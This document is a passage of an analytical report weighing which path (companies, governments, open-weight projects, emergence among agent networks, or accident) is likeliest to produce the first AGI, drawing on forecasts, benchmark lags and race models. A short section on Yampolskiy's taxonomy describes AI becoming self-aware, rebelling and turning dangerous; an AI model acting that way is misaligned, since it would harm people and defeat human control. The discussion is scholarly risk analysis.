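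The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, has a different aim. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, but the stated goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade. In one project, 32 partners will apply AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. Another aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. These uses of AI in science would be valuable even if no one ever built AGI.

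By its first anniversary the mission had started 297 projects at 369 institutions and brought a supercomputer, Lux, into service. Its partners had committed US$2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, so it depends heavily on technology from outside the government. Its own grants are much smaller. In March 2026 it offered US$293 million in a call for proposals, less than half of one per cent of the yearly sum that Levin and Maas had in mind, and Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports another US$159 million in awards that October. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to respond to reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission. The mission could still give the government some of the staff, data and computers that a later AGI project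 would need.

In China the state does more to set the direction. The RAND Forecasting Initiative contrasts the American plan of July 2025, which relies on private enterprise, with the Chinese plan of the same month, which relies on state-led development. But state direction has not always produced results. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthroughs were happening elsewhere when their own government had published a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier. Since then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have mostly caught up, largely with open-weight models.

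American export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry limit how many chips a Chinese state project could get. Epoch AI expects this to keep China from narrowing the gap much for two or three years, but is less sure after that. It sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government may push harder for AGI. European governments have less to build on or take over. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are six to 12 months behind the leaders.

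A government could skip most of the race through a takeover, which would give it the leading models, staff and data centres together. DARPA's failure and the Genesis Mission's modest budget are little evidence of how likely a takeover is. US politicians have at least raised the idea. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would give the government a form of control by making companies submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. It would also ask the department to set out options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

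Forecasts about a "Manhattan Project" for AI differ in what they count. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* would count a single investment of at least US$10 billion, or the nationalisation of a laboratory worth more than that, but not many small grants. The 297 projects of the Genesis Mission would probably not qualify. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is much stricter and requires, among other conditions, that at least 200 researchers move to a secure site. It is based on a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a government-led project will be under way by some time between late 2026 and 2028.

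*When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question, is the longest-running forecast. When it had 86 forecasters, the median was 27 June 2027, and about one in eight forecasters expected no such project before 2050, if each forecast was a single date. The median then moved three months later in a year, from 22 November 2027 in October 2025 to 19 February 2028 by October 2026, when there were 91 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from July 2026 to July 2033, so it still gave a 25% chance to dates that had mostly passed without an obvious launch. Some forecasters had probably not updated their answers.

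A government project would also need time after its launch to succeed. Levin and Maas estimate that the Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. An AGI project that began in February 2028, the median launch date, and took as long would finish in August 2031, nine months after Metaculus' median date for the first general AI system, 8 November 2030. Both medians are very uncertain, but the comparison shows why a government that started late would be tempted to take over a company instead of building a laboratory.

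A secret project could make this public evidence misleading. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that a secret American or Chinese project would at least have caused persistent rumours, because AI research was so open. That argument is weaker now that the leading companies publish less, and Levin and Maas also pointed out that a state could spread the work over many sites or secretly support private firms. The amount of hardware needed is a better reason to doubt that a secret project exists. The leading companies will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips, and a state would struggle to buy and power that many chips unnoticed. It could more easily hide an arrangement with a company that already had them.

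Governments can also affect who wins the race to AGI without building it themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Sabotage could shift the lead from one country's companies to the other's. Because the model's only players are the two states, it cannot show whether a ministry or a company would build the AGI in either country.

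### Open projects

The main advantage of open projects is that many groups can try many ideas at once on a published model without paying to train it again.

That original model almost always comes from a company. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the most discussed open models used to be Meta's Llama models but over the past year have all been Chinese. Their makers release the weights but keep much else private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Volunteers can modify such a model but can't fully reproduce it.

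They also depend on companies to keep publishing. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones, then said it would eventually release open versions of its next generation. Baidu moved towards open models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A community project that trained its own models would not depend on companies to publish theirs, but it would have to find the computing power. One of the most open projects, run by a public consortium in Switzerland, released the weights, data and code of its national model, but it relied on public supercomputers for training.

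#### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next major open release, so two measurements a month apart can differ widely.

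*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks instead of one index. It divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Around May 2026, the lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

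The difference suggests that developers of open models train on the public questions, deliberately or not, which makes their models look better than they are. The private results could understate open models, because testers often run them through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and some providers may run them badly. The benchmark study nevertheless suggests that open models may lag even further behind in real work than on private tests, because the big closed laboratories have more customers to learn from.

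Two groups have measured how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the lag had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's capability index. Other results in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's work on the subject.

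| Date | What the tests cover | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| About May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| About May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months | AISI |
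| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months | Barry |
| 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days | Raschka |

General indexes show a shorter lag than tests of cyber skills or visual reasoning, so an open model that seems three months behind may be further behind in some of the abilities that AGI needs. Mixing the two kinds of result can also make catching up look faster than it is. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks, but this did not refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber skills. Barry's October figure of six to seven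 months for a Chinese model falls within Amodei's range.

Extending a trend line is even riskier. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on another Artificial Analysis index. The line reached zero on 3 December, the day on which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin was joking about the precision and gave a good reason not to believe the forecast, which was that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

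Mozilla's report contains a similar trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which can currently do tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's example is a reason not to rely on this projection until that happens.

#### Distillation and falling costs

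Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps keep the lag short. Epoch AI estimates that it may let a laboratory approach the best models' general abilities with several times less computing power. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

How well a distilled model performs depends on its size. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it can bring an open project close to the leader but can hardly take it past. A company could stop outsiders from copying its best model by not releasing it. To get ahead, an open project would need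 its own methods and probably large-scale training by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

Falling costs similarly help open projects reach any fixed level of ability sooner, but not necessarily first. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Volunteers can therefore soon afford to do what previously only a large company could do. But the company also gets the cheaper computing and uses it to move ahead.

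Someone who favours open projects could reply that a lag of three months is tiny compared with the years of uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. How much the lag matters depends largely on how long the last step takes. Suppose a company has a model that is one advance short of AGI, and an equally good open model appears three months later. If the advance takes the company a year, volunteers have nine months to find it first. If it takes two months, the company reaches AGI before the open model appears. Volunteers would have the best chance if the last step were long and needed ideas more than computing power. So far, though, the five open-weight releases for which Raschka gives a lag were all behind when they came out, by 64 to 175 days.

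### Why counting projects does not help

Counting the projects of each type might help estimate their chances. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) identified 72 active projects in 37 countries. About half were in private companies, and academic institutions had the next largest share. About half of all the projects published their code. Nine had identifiable military links, mostly through basic research, and the survey found no large government project.

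If each project had an equal chance, companies would have about 50%, projects with open code about 50%, and those with military links 12.5%. These groups overlap. More importantly, the projects never had equal chances, since the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

Weighting the projects by staff would not have worked well either. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic efforts to model the brain, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project. Neither academic effort produced AGI, and the Human Brain Project ended in 2023. Anthropic, which made the highest-scoring model in Raschka's comparison, did not exist until 2021.

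The total also depends on how thoroughly people search. The previous survey found 45 projects active in 2017, but Fitzgerald and colleagues later searched more broadly and found that at least 70 had been active that year. If every project were given an equal chance, the broader search alone would have lowered that chance from 1 in 45 to 1 in 70. They call their own total a lower bound because they searched mainly in English and used only public information. Their survey is more useful for showing what kinds of project existed. It found no large state programme, which was reasonable evidence that no government was openly racing to AGI in 2020, and a forecaster could repeat the search today.

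### Which comparisons the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for ranking companies above independent open projects. Companies train nearly all the models that such projects start from, have far more computing power, and can use anything the projects publish. To overtake them, an independent project would need a new idea that required little computing power and that companies were slow to copy, or a long halt in the companies' progress.

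Companies should also rank above governments, but with less confidence. No public programme in the United States or China is both large enough and aimed at AGI, and a new one would start behind the companies. The government path would become much more likely if a state took over a leading laboratory. That could happen quickly, and nobody can estimate its probability from budgets or benchmarks.

It is less clear whether governments or independent open projects should rank higher. An independent project already has models a few months behind the best, while no state is known to have an AGI project. But a state can buy computing power or seize a laboratory, which volunteers cannot do. That is a fair reason to rank governments higher, though it rests more on what states could do than on what they have done. Under the broader definition of open source, which includes companies' own releases, the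 order could easily reverse.

None of these measurements gives a probability. A 93-day lag could leave open models with almost no chance or a fair one, depending on how often the leaders are overtaken. To turn the lag into odds, forecasters need to know how often a laboratory three months behind has made the next major advance, and three eras of language models are too few to estimate that.

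## Evidence on emergence and accident

People use the word "emergent" for three different claims about AI: that a single model gains unpredicted abilities as it grows, that many agents together have a general ability none of them has alone, and that a network becomes intelligent without anyone designing it to. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others. Unpredicted abilities in a single model matter for the accidental path, because they affect how likely a company is to build something more general than it meant to. They don't belong to the emergent path, which needs many interacting systems.

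### Unexpected abilities in a single model

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its average error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that did not improve so smoothly. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at 68 billion.

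The jumps might have come from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Neither rule gives credit for getting closer to the right answer.

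Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

As language models get larger, their chance of a perfect answer rises sharply from almost nothing, while the number of wrong digits falls steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance when only perfect answers counted. The researchers also created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

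Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where answers cannot earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues tested LaMDA on such tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and its jumps disappeared there too. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on two large exam benchmarks, performance improved only after the model's training error had dropped below a certain level, whether measured by the Brier score or by plain accuracy.

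Later experiments suggest that both sides had overlooked chance. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a second attempt would have turned out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small language model to random values and retrained it from 80 different random starts. When a tenth of the new training data was multiple-choice questions, the 80 copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% on a broad exam because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. Copies of a model three times as large all scored about 25% or above. A larger model mainly had a better chance of learning the format.

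Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism for such sudden jumps in ability in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed models of five sizes through training, with ten random starts for each size. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models. Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens it uses. When they copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version immediately gained most of the skill.

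A company can therefore be surprised by when, or whether, a skill appears. But the skills in these experiments were narrow, and GPT-3 had over 400 times as many parameters as the largest model that Baherwani and colleagues studied. General intelligence requires many skills, and if a thousand of them each appeared suddenly but at different times, the total would still rise fairly smoothly. A sudden leap to AGI is more plausible if a model has nearly everything it needs but lacks one skill, such as storing long-term memories, whose absence limits the others.

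### Groups of agents

The case for a patchwork AGI is largely economic. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use many cheaper, specialised agents. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let agents find one another and pass on work. As more agents join, the network covers more human skills. It could become general slowly, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks. High costs of connecting agents would delay both. The network might also include people hired for narrow jobs, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals.

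A network of AI systems would be the first AGI only if it became general before any single system did. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Mozilla's report gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, and at that rate a three-hour limit would grow to more than 13 hours in a year. As single models improve, there are fewer tasks that a network can do and its best member can't, and the argument for the network depends on those tasks. This growth does not refute the argument, because better models also make better members of a network.

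Whether groups do so depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving them the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is close to Tomašev's example of a task that suits a network. On planning tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. If that pattern continues, teams will lose much of their advantage as single agents approach general ability. The pattern is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains just over a third of the variation in results.

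In those teams, the researchers decided how the agents would work together. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let four different models organise themselves. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right alone |
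|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Without help, the teams never beat their best member, although they came within two points of it on four of the five benchmarks. Pappu and colleagues' headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, makes the teams look much worse because it compares them with the last column, a level they could reach only by judging perfectly which member to trust on each question. When the researchers told the teams which member had the most expertise on a question, the teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but a real network would have to identify that member itself.

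Transcripts from a separate set of tasks, such as ranking survival gear after a shipwreck, suggest why the teams struggled. Members without expertise often proposed a compromise with the expert instead of deferring, and teams of eight did worse relative to their expert than teams of two. This is discouraging for a large network that settles things by discussion, but would be less of a problem for one that sends each task to a single specialist.

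He, Cai and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. Groups use more computing than single agents, so the researchers compared each group with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens. They counted the independent agents as successful if any one of them had the right answer. No method of choosing among independent answers can beat that score, so a group that does must have gained something from its members' communication.

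When every agent had the same information, existing methods of group work could not beat a simple majority vote among independent agents. When the researchers split the necessary facts among the agents, groups that shared their facts beat the harder standard with models of three sizes, by about a third with the largest. Identical agents also organised themselves. Each could read only one message but could give that right to another agent, and some agents collected enough rights to read everything. These hubs raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. On three further benchmarks, training on the group's own checked work improved each new generation of agents for four to six generations.

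This is the best evidence here that a group can solve problems that none of its members can solve alone. It also suggests that the advantage comes from pooling information that was divided among the members, as it is when firms keep their data private, rather than from greater reasoning ability. A single model with all the facts might do as well.

Many proposals for AGI made of agents describe systems that people would design, rather than ones that would emerge undesigned. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that systems which break a task into parts and assign them to suitable agents are a more promising route than enlarging a single model. If a company designed and sold such a system, most people would say the company had built AGI. Collectives of agents could also matter mainly after AGI, since *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, lists them among the routes from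 AGI to superintelligence.

### Networks that nobody designed

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might form even without a central coordinator, if agents borrowed or bought skills from one another. The closest thing to a test so far is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having over two million registered agents and no human users. The agents post, comment and vote. The site's creators designed its features, but nobody assigned the agents roles or a common goal.

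Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, placed agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post tasks. The hardest were questions from benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. Others required agents to combine information from several contributors, and the easiest required only counting in turn. The network did far worse on the hardest questions than the best models did alone. Agents rarely combined the scattered information, mostly because nobody replied, though those that did reply often combined it correctly. Even the counting tasks usually got no response.

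Having two million agents was therefore not enough by itself to produce collective intelligence. The result is weaker evidence about networks whose members have a reason to cooperate. An agent on Moltbook gained nothing by answering a stranger's question, whereas an agent in the economy that Tomašev and colleagues describe would get paid. Li and colleagues also compared the network with leading models, which may be stronger than the ones its members use, so a group could outperform its best member and still fail that comparison.

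Better models might not fix the lack of interaction. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) attributes the limits of such networks to who interacts with whom. Its measure of group interaction stayed the same across 22 models from ten vendors under the same rules. That is nearly true by definition, because the measure describes the network's shape, not its members' abilities. The finding that a few agents became more dominant as groups grew from 8 to 100 is more informative. In the small groups that He and colleagues studied, hubs helped because one agent could read every fact, which no agent could do for a network of millions.

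### Building AGI by mistake

In the forum thread *AI origin question*, Manfred argued against the accidental path on the grounds that anyone who could build AGI by mistake could also build it on purpose. hairyfigment replied that people might use the knowledge for profit before they knew it was enough for AGI. Manfred answered that most of the work would be ordinary research rather than work for immediate gain, and still expected someone to build AGI deliberately.

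Another commenter, Viliam, thought the share-trading program had the strongest incentive to become general of those listed in the thread, because it would have to judge whether a nanotechnology firm's plans were realistic. An advertising program would only need to make nanotechnology sound interesting. Viliam added that an incentive to solve a problem does not mean the problem has been solved.

The history of language models counts against Manfred's premise. Wei and colleagues describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model. Google later succeeded with PaLM, which was the same general type of model with about three times as many parameters. OpenAI already had most of what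 was needed without knowing it, so people can evidently produce an ability before they understand enough to aim for it.

Manfred's conclusion has held up better than the premise. Programs for trading shares or writing advertisements did not become general first. The most general systems came from organisations that wanted to build them, including OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already among the largest AGI projects in the 2020 survey. hairyfigment was right that companies would sell the technology before anyone knew whether it was enough for AGI, but the companies selling the leading models are also trying to build AGI.

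The accidental path requires developers who don't expect AGI and are trying to build something else entirely. Language models provide many examples of abilities their developers didn't expect, but few of developers who wanted something else entirely. A modern trading firm could still produce AGI by accident, perhaps by retraining a published model on financial data, but it would have to do so before companies that have far more computing power and are trying to build AGI. Falling costs will make accidents easier, but someone else will probably have built AGI deliberately before a trading firm can afford to build it by accident.

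The case is harder to classify when a company is trying to build AGI. Suppose it trains an artificial programmer as an ordinary product, expects AGI to take another three years, and finds that the product already meets the threshold. Whether this was an accident depends on which counts, the company's goal of building AGI or the product's narrower purpose, and neither side of the forum debate settled that.

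### Yampolskiy's "least likely path"

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) calls the film plot in which machines become self-aware, rebel and decide to destroy humanity "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. This seems to support ranking emergence last, but the statement appears in the abstract without a numerical estimate or an argument.

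The rest of the paper sorts the ways AI could become dangerous by cause and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. The table gives an example of each.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone designs an AI to kill | Hackers take over a safe system |
| By mistake | Designers give it the wrong goals | It misunderstands a command |
| Environment | Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a critical bit |
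| Independently | A self-improving system becomes self-aware | Safe AIs become dangerous as a group |

Two of these entries are hard to reconcile with the abstract. If self-awareness is the least likely path, it is less likely than receiving a hostile AI from aliens. Yampolskiy also calls self-improvement one of the most likely ways to create superintelligent AI and warns that such a system could become self-aware, so the film plot would begin with something he considers likely.

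Yampolskiy could answer that the plot has several steps. A system would have to become self-aware, rebel *because* of it, and decide to destroy humanity, and the whole sequence can be improbable even if the first step is likely enough. That is a sound defence of his view of the full plot, but it doesn't show that unplanned general ability is unlikely, since a system could have that without being self-aware or hostile. He was also ranking ways for AI to become dangerous, not ways for AGI to arise. More relevantly, he writes elsewhere in the paper that people will "most likely" design or evolve any advanced intelligent software directly, instead of obtaining it complete from an unknown source. But he gives no numbers for that either, and software that people evolve could have abilities that nobody planned.

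Readers cannot check the claim about self-awareness directly, because there is no accepted test for it in machines. But they could sort the AI incidents of the past eleven years into the eight boxes and count them. If most incidents came from misuse and design mistakes, that would support Yampolskiy's emphasis on human causes. The count would be weaker evidence about future superintelligent systems, which could fail in ways that today's systems can't.

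### Why these paths are hard to rank

No path has produced an undisputed AGI, but companies have made measurable progress towards it. Language models have developed dozens of unexpected abilities, which are small precedents for the accidental path, but none is close to general intelligence. The main precedent for undesigned networks is Moltbook, where most agents did not answer one another. One failed example is weak evidence about the chances of later networks with better agents and real incentives.

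Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a collection of specialised experts would be a general intelligence, and that AGI may already be forming as such skills accumulate, in which case the emergent path could be ahead now. Li and colleagues require a group to do better than its best member, and found no sign of this on Moltbook. He and colleagues observed it in small groups with information divided among the members. Two forecasters who agreed about everything a network's agents could do in 2030 could still disagree about whether the network had become intelligent.

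People are also likely to relabel an emergent or accidental AGI as a company's achievement. If a company's coding assistant turned out to be generally intelligent, the company would announce it as a success, and most histories would agree. If a network of agents became generally intelligent and most of them ran on one firm's models, that firm could also claim the credit. People already count GPT-3's unexpected abilities as part of OpenAI's success.

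Relabelling cases can change the ranking of paths without changing the forecast of what will happen. In the illustrative cross-classification of builders, companies had an 80% chance of building the first AGI and governments had 10%. Suppose that in 30% of the cases where a company built it first, the makers had not expected that particular model to be general. Counting those cases as accidents instead of company successes moves 24 percentage points, which lowers the company path to 56% and raises accident from near the bottom to second, ahead of governments.

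Under the strict definitions, the evidence for ranking emergence and accident below deliberate work by companies is better than the evidence for ranking them against each other. A forecaster could reasonably put emergence above accident if they expect agents to start paying one another for work, or accident above emergence if they think Moltbook's problems will last and companies will keep training models they only partly understand. Both views fit the experiments so far, so a forecaster has good reason to leave the two paths unranked.

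## Assumptions that change the order

People who agree about all the current evidence can still rank the paths differently, because a ranking also depends on assumptions about the future, such as how fast companies will progress and whether a government will start a serious project. A simple race model shows how much these assumptions matter.

### A race between companies and a government

Suppose each path has an arrival rate, which is its chance per unit of time of producing AGI if no path has done so yet. If the rates never change, a path's chance of coming first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. With a company rate of 0.2 a year and a government rate of 0.1, the reasoning goes as follows:

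1. Two paths will almost never produce AGI on the same day. The chance that a company succeeds on a given day is about 0.2/365, and the chance that a government does is about 0.1/365.
2. The chance that one or the other succeeds that day is the sum, 0.3/365. If AGI arrives that day, the chance that a company built it is therefore 0.2/0.3, or two thirds.
3. The same calculation applies to every other day, so the chance is two thirds whenever AGI arrives.

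Economists have long used this model for firms competing to patent an invention. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces it to papers by Loury (1979) and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in which a firm that invests more can expect to succeed sooner.

If all paths start together, halving every rate leaves each path's chance of winning unchanged, so a general slowdown doesn't affect the ranking. A slowdown can affect it if one path starts late. Suppose companies have a rate of 0.2 a year from now on, and a government programme starts in year 3 with a rate of 0.4. The chance that companies have not succeeded by then is e^(−0.2 × 3), or 54.9%, so they have a 45.1% chance of winning before the government starts. After that, their share of the combined rate is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Their total chance of winning is 45.1% + 54.9% × 1/3, or about 63%.

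If the company rate is 0.05 instead, the same calculation gives 13.9% + 86.1% × 1/9, or about 23%, and the government becomes the favourite. The two are equally likely at a company rate of about 0.13, which means an average wait of a little over seven years.

Slowing both sides down has a similar effect, because a three-year head start matters less in a longer race. With rates of 0.05 for companies and 0.1 for the government, the same ratio as before, companies win only 43% of the time. At the original rates, the race would be even if the government started in about 17 months instead of three years.

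Constant rates favor late starters because they imply that a company with ten years of work behind it is no closer to AGI than when it began. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models progress that builds on itself. Labs race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and their research speeds up as their models improve. At full speed this takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the progress and three for the second. A state starting from nothing would have little hope of catching a company already halfway. If progress toward AGI speeds up like this, 23% is too low for companies. Constant rates are more suitable if the main obstacle is an idea that could occur to anyone at any time.

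### Which path each assumption favours

The rates themselves depend on further assumptions.

| Assumption | Paths it favours if true | Paths it favours if false |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is only a few years away | Companies | Governments and others that start late |
| AGI needs enormous computing power | Companies and governments | Independent open projects, accident |
| AGI needs a new idea | Independent open projects, including universities | Companies, and governments willing to spend |
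| Methods spread quickly | Open projects, governments that start late | Companies |
| States take over leading laboratories | Governments | Companies |
| Regulation slows the leading companies | Any path the rules do not cover | Companies |
| AGI resembles past megaprojects | Governments | Companies |

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much computation a human brain performs and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. At the low end, a small group could afford to run such a system, while at the high end even the richest company would first need chip production to expand vastly.

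The order also depends on how much more computing power speeds up a project. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. If arrival rates followed the same rule, a company with 100 times the computing power of an independent group would have ten times its rate, and the group would win one race in eleven. But eleven such groups, each trying something different, would together be slightly more likely to win than the company. If pace rose in direct proportion to computing power, it would take more than a hundred such groups to have the better chance. Both results assume that a small group has enough computing power to succeed at all; otherwise, adding more groups won't help.

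If AGI needs a new idea, the government path loses the most probability, because its main advantage is a large budget and money is a poor way to get a particular idea quickly. Universities and volunteers become much more likely to build AGI only if it also needs little computing power, so a forecaster can't judge these two assumptions separately.

A lead matters less when methods spread faster. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. All labs then have the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so they lose much of their reason to hurry. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they only partly have this effect. Even in the extreme case, a volunteer group would know as much as a company but have fewer chips. A state that starts late but can buy chips would gain more from fast spread than a volunteer group would.

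#### Takeovers and regulation

A state that plans to take over the leading laboratories has to do so before one of them builds AGI. Suppose companies build AGI at a rate of 0.2 and the state takes over all the leading laboratories at a rate of 0.1. The probability that a company builds AGI first is then 0.2/0.3, or 67%. If the company rate is 0.05, the probability falls to 33%. Slower progress gives the state more time both to take over the laboratories and to start its own project.

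The forecasters and policy experts in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a 34% probability to a government-led project, including only 4% for nationalising a company partway through the work. They thought the government would probably prefer less coercive arrangements that let it draw on private talent. *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* argues that governments may not need a takeover, because most military technologies are unlike the atomic bomb, to which Leopold Aschenbrenner compares AGI. If AGI is used in thousands of products, a state can keep its own uses secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies it.

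It is unclear whether a takeover would speed up the work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers what would happen if Western projects merged into one. They would stop racing each other, but the United States might then develop AI faster or slower in its race with China, and China might speed up in response. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft, which would slow the spread of its methods.

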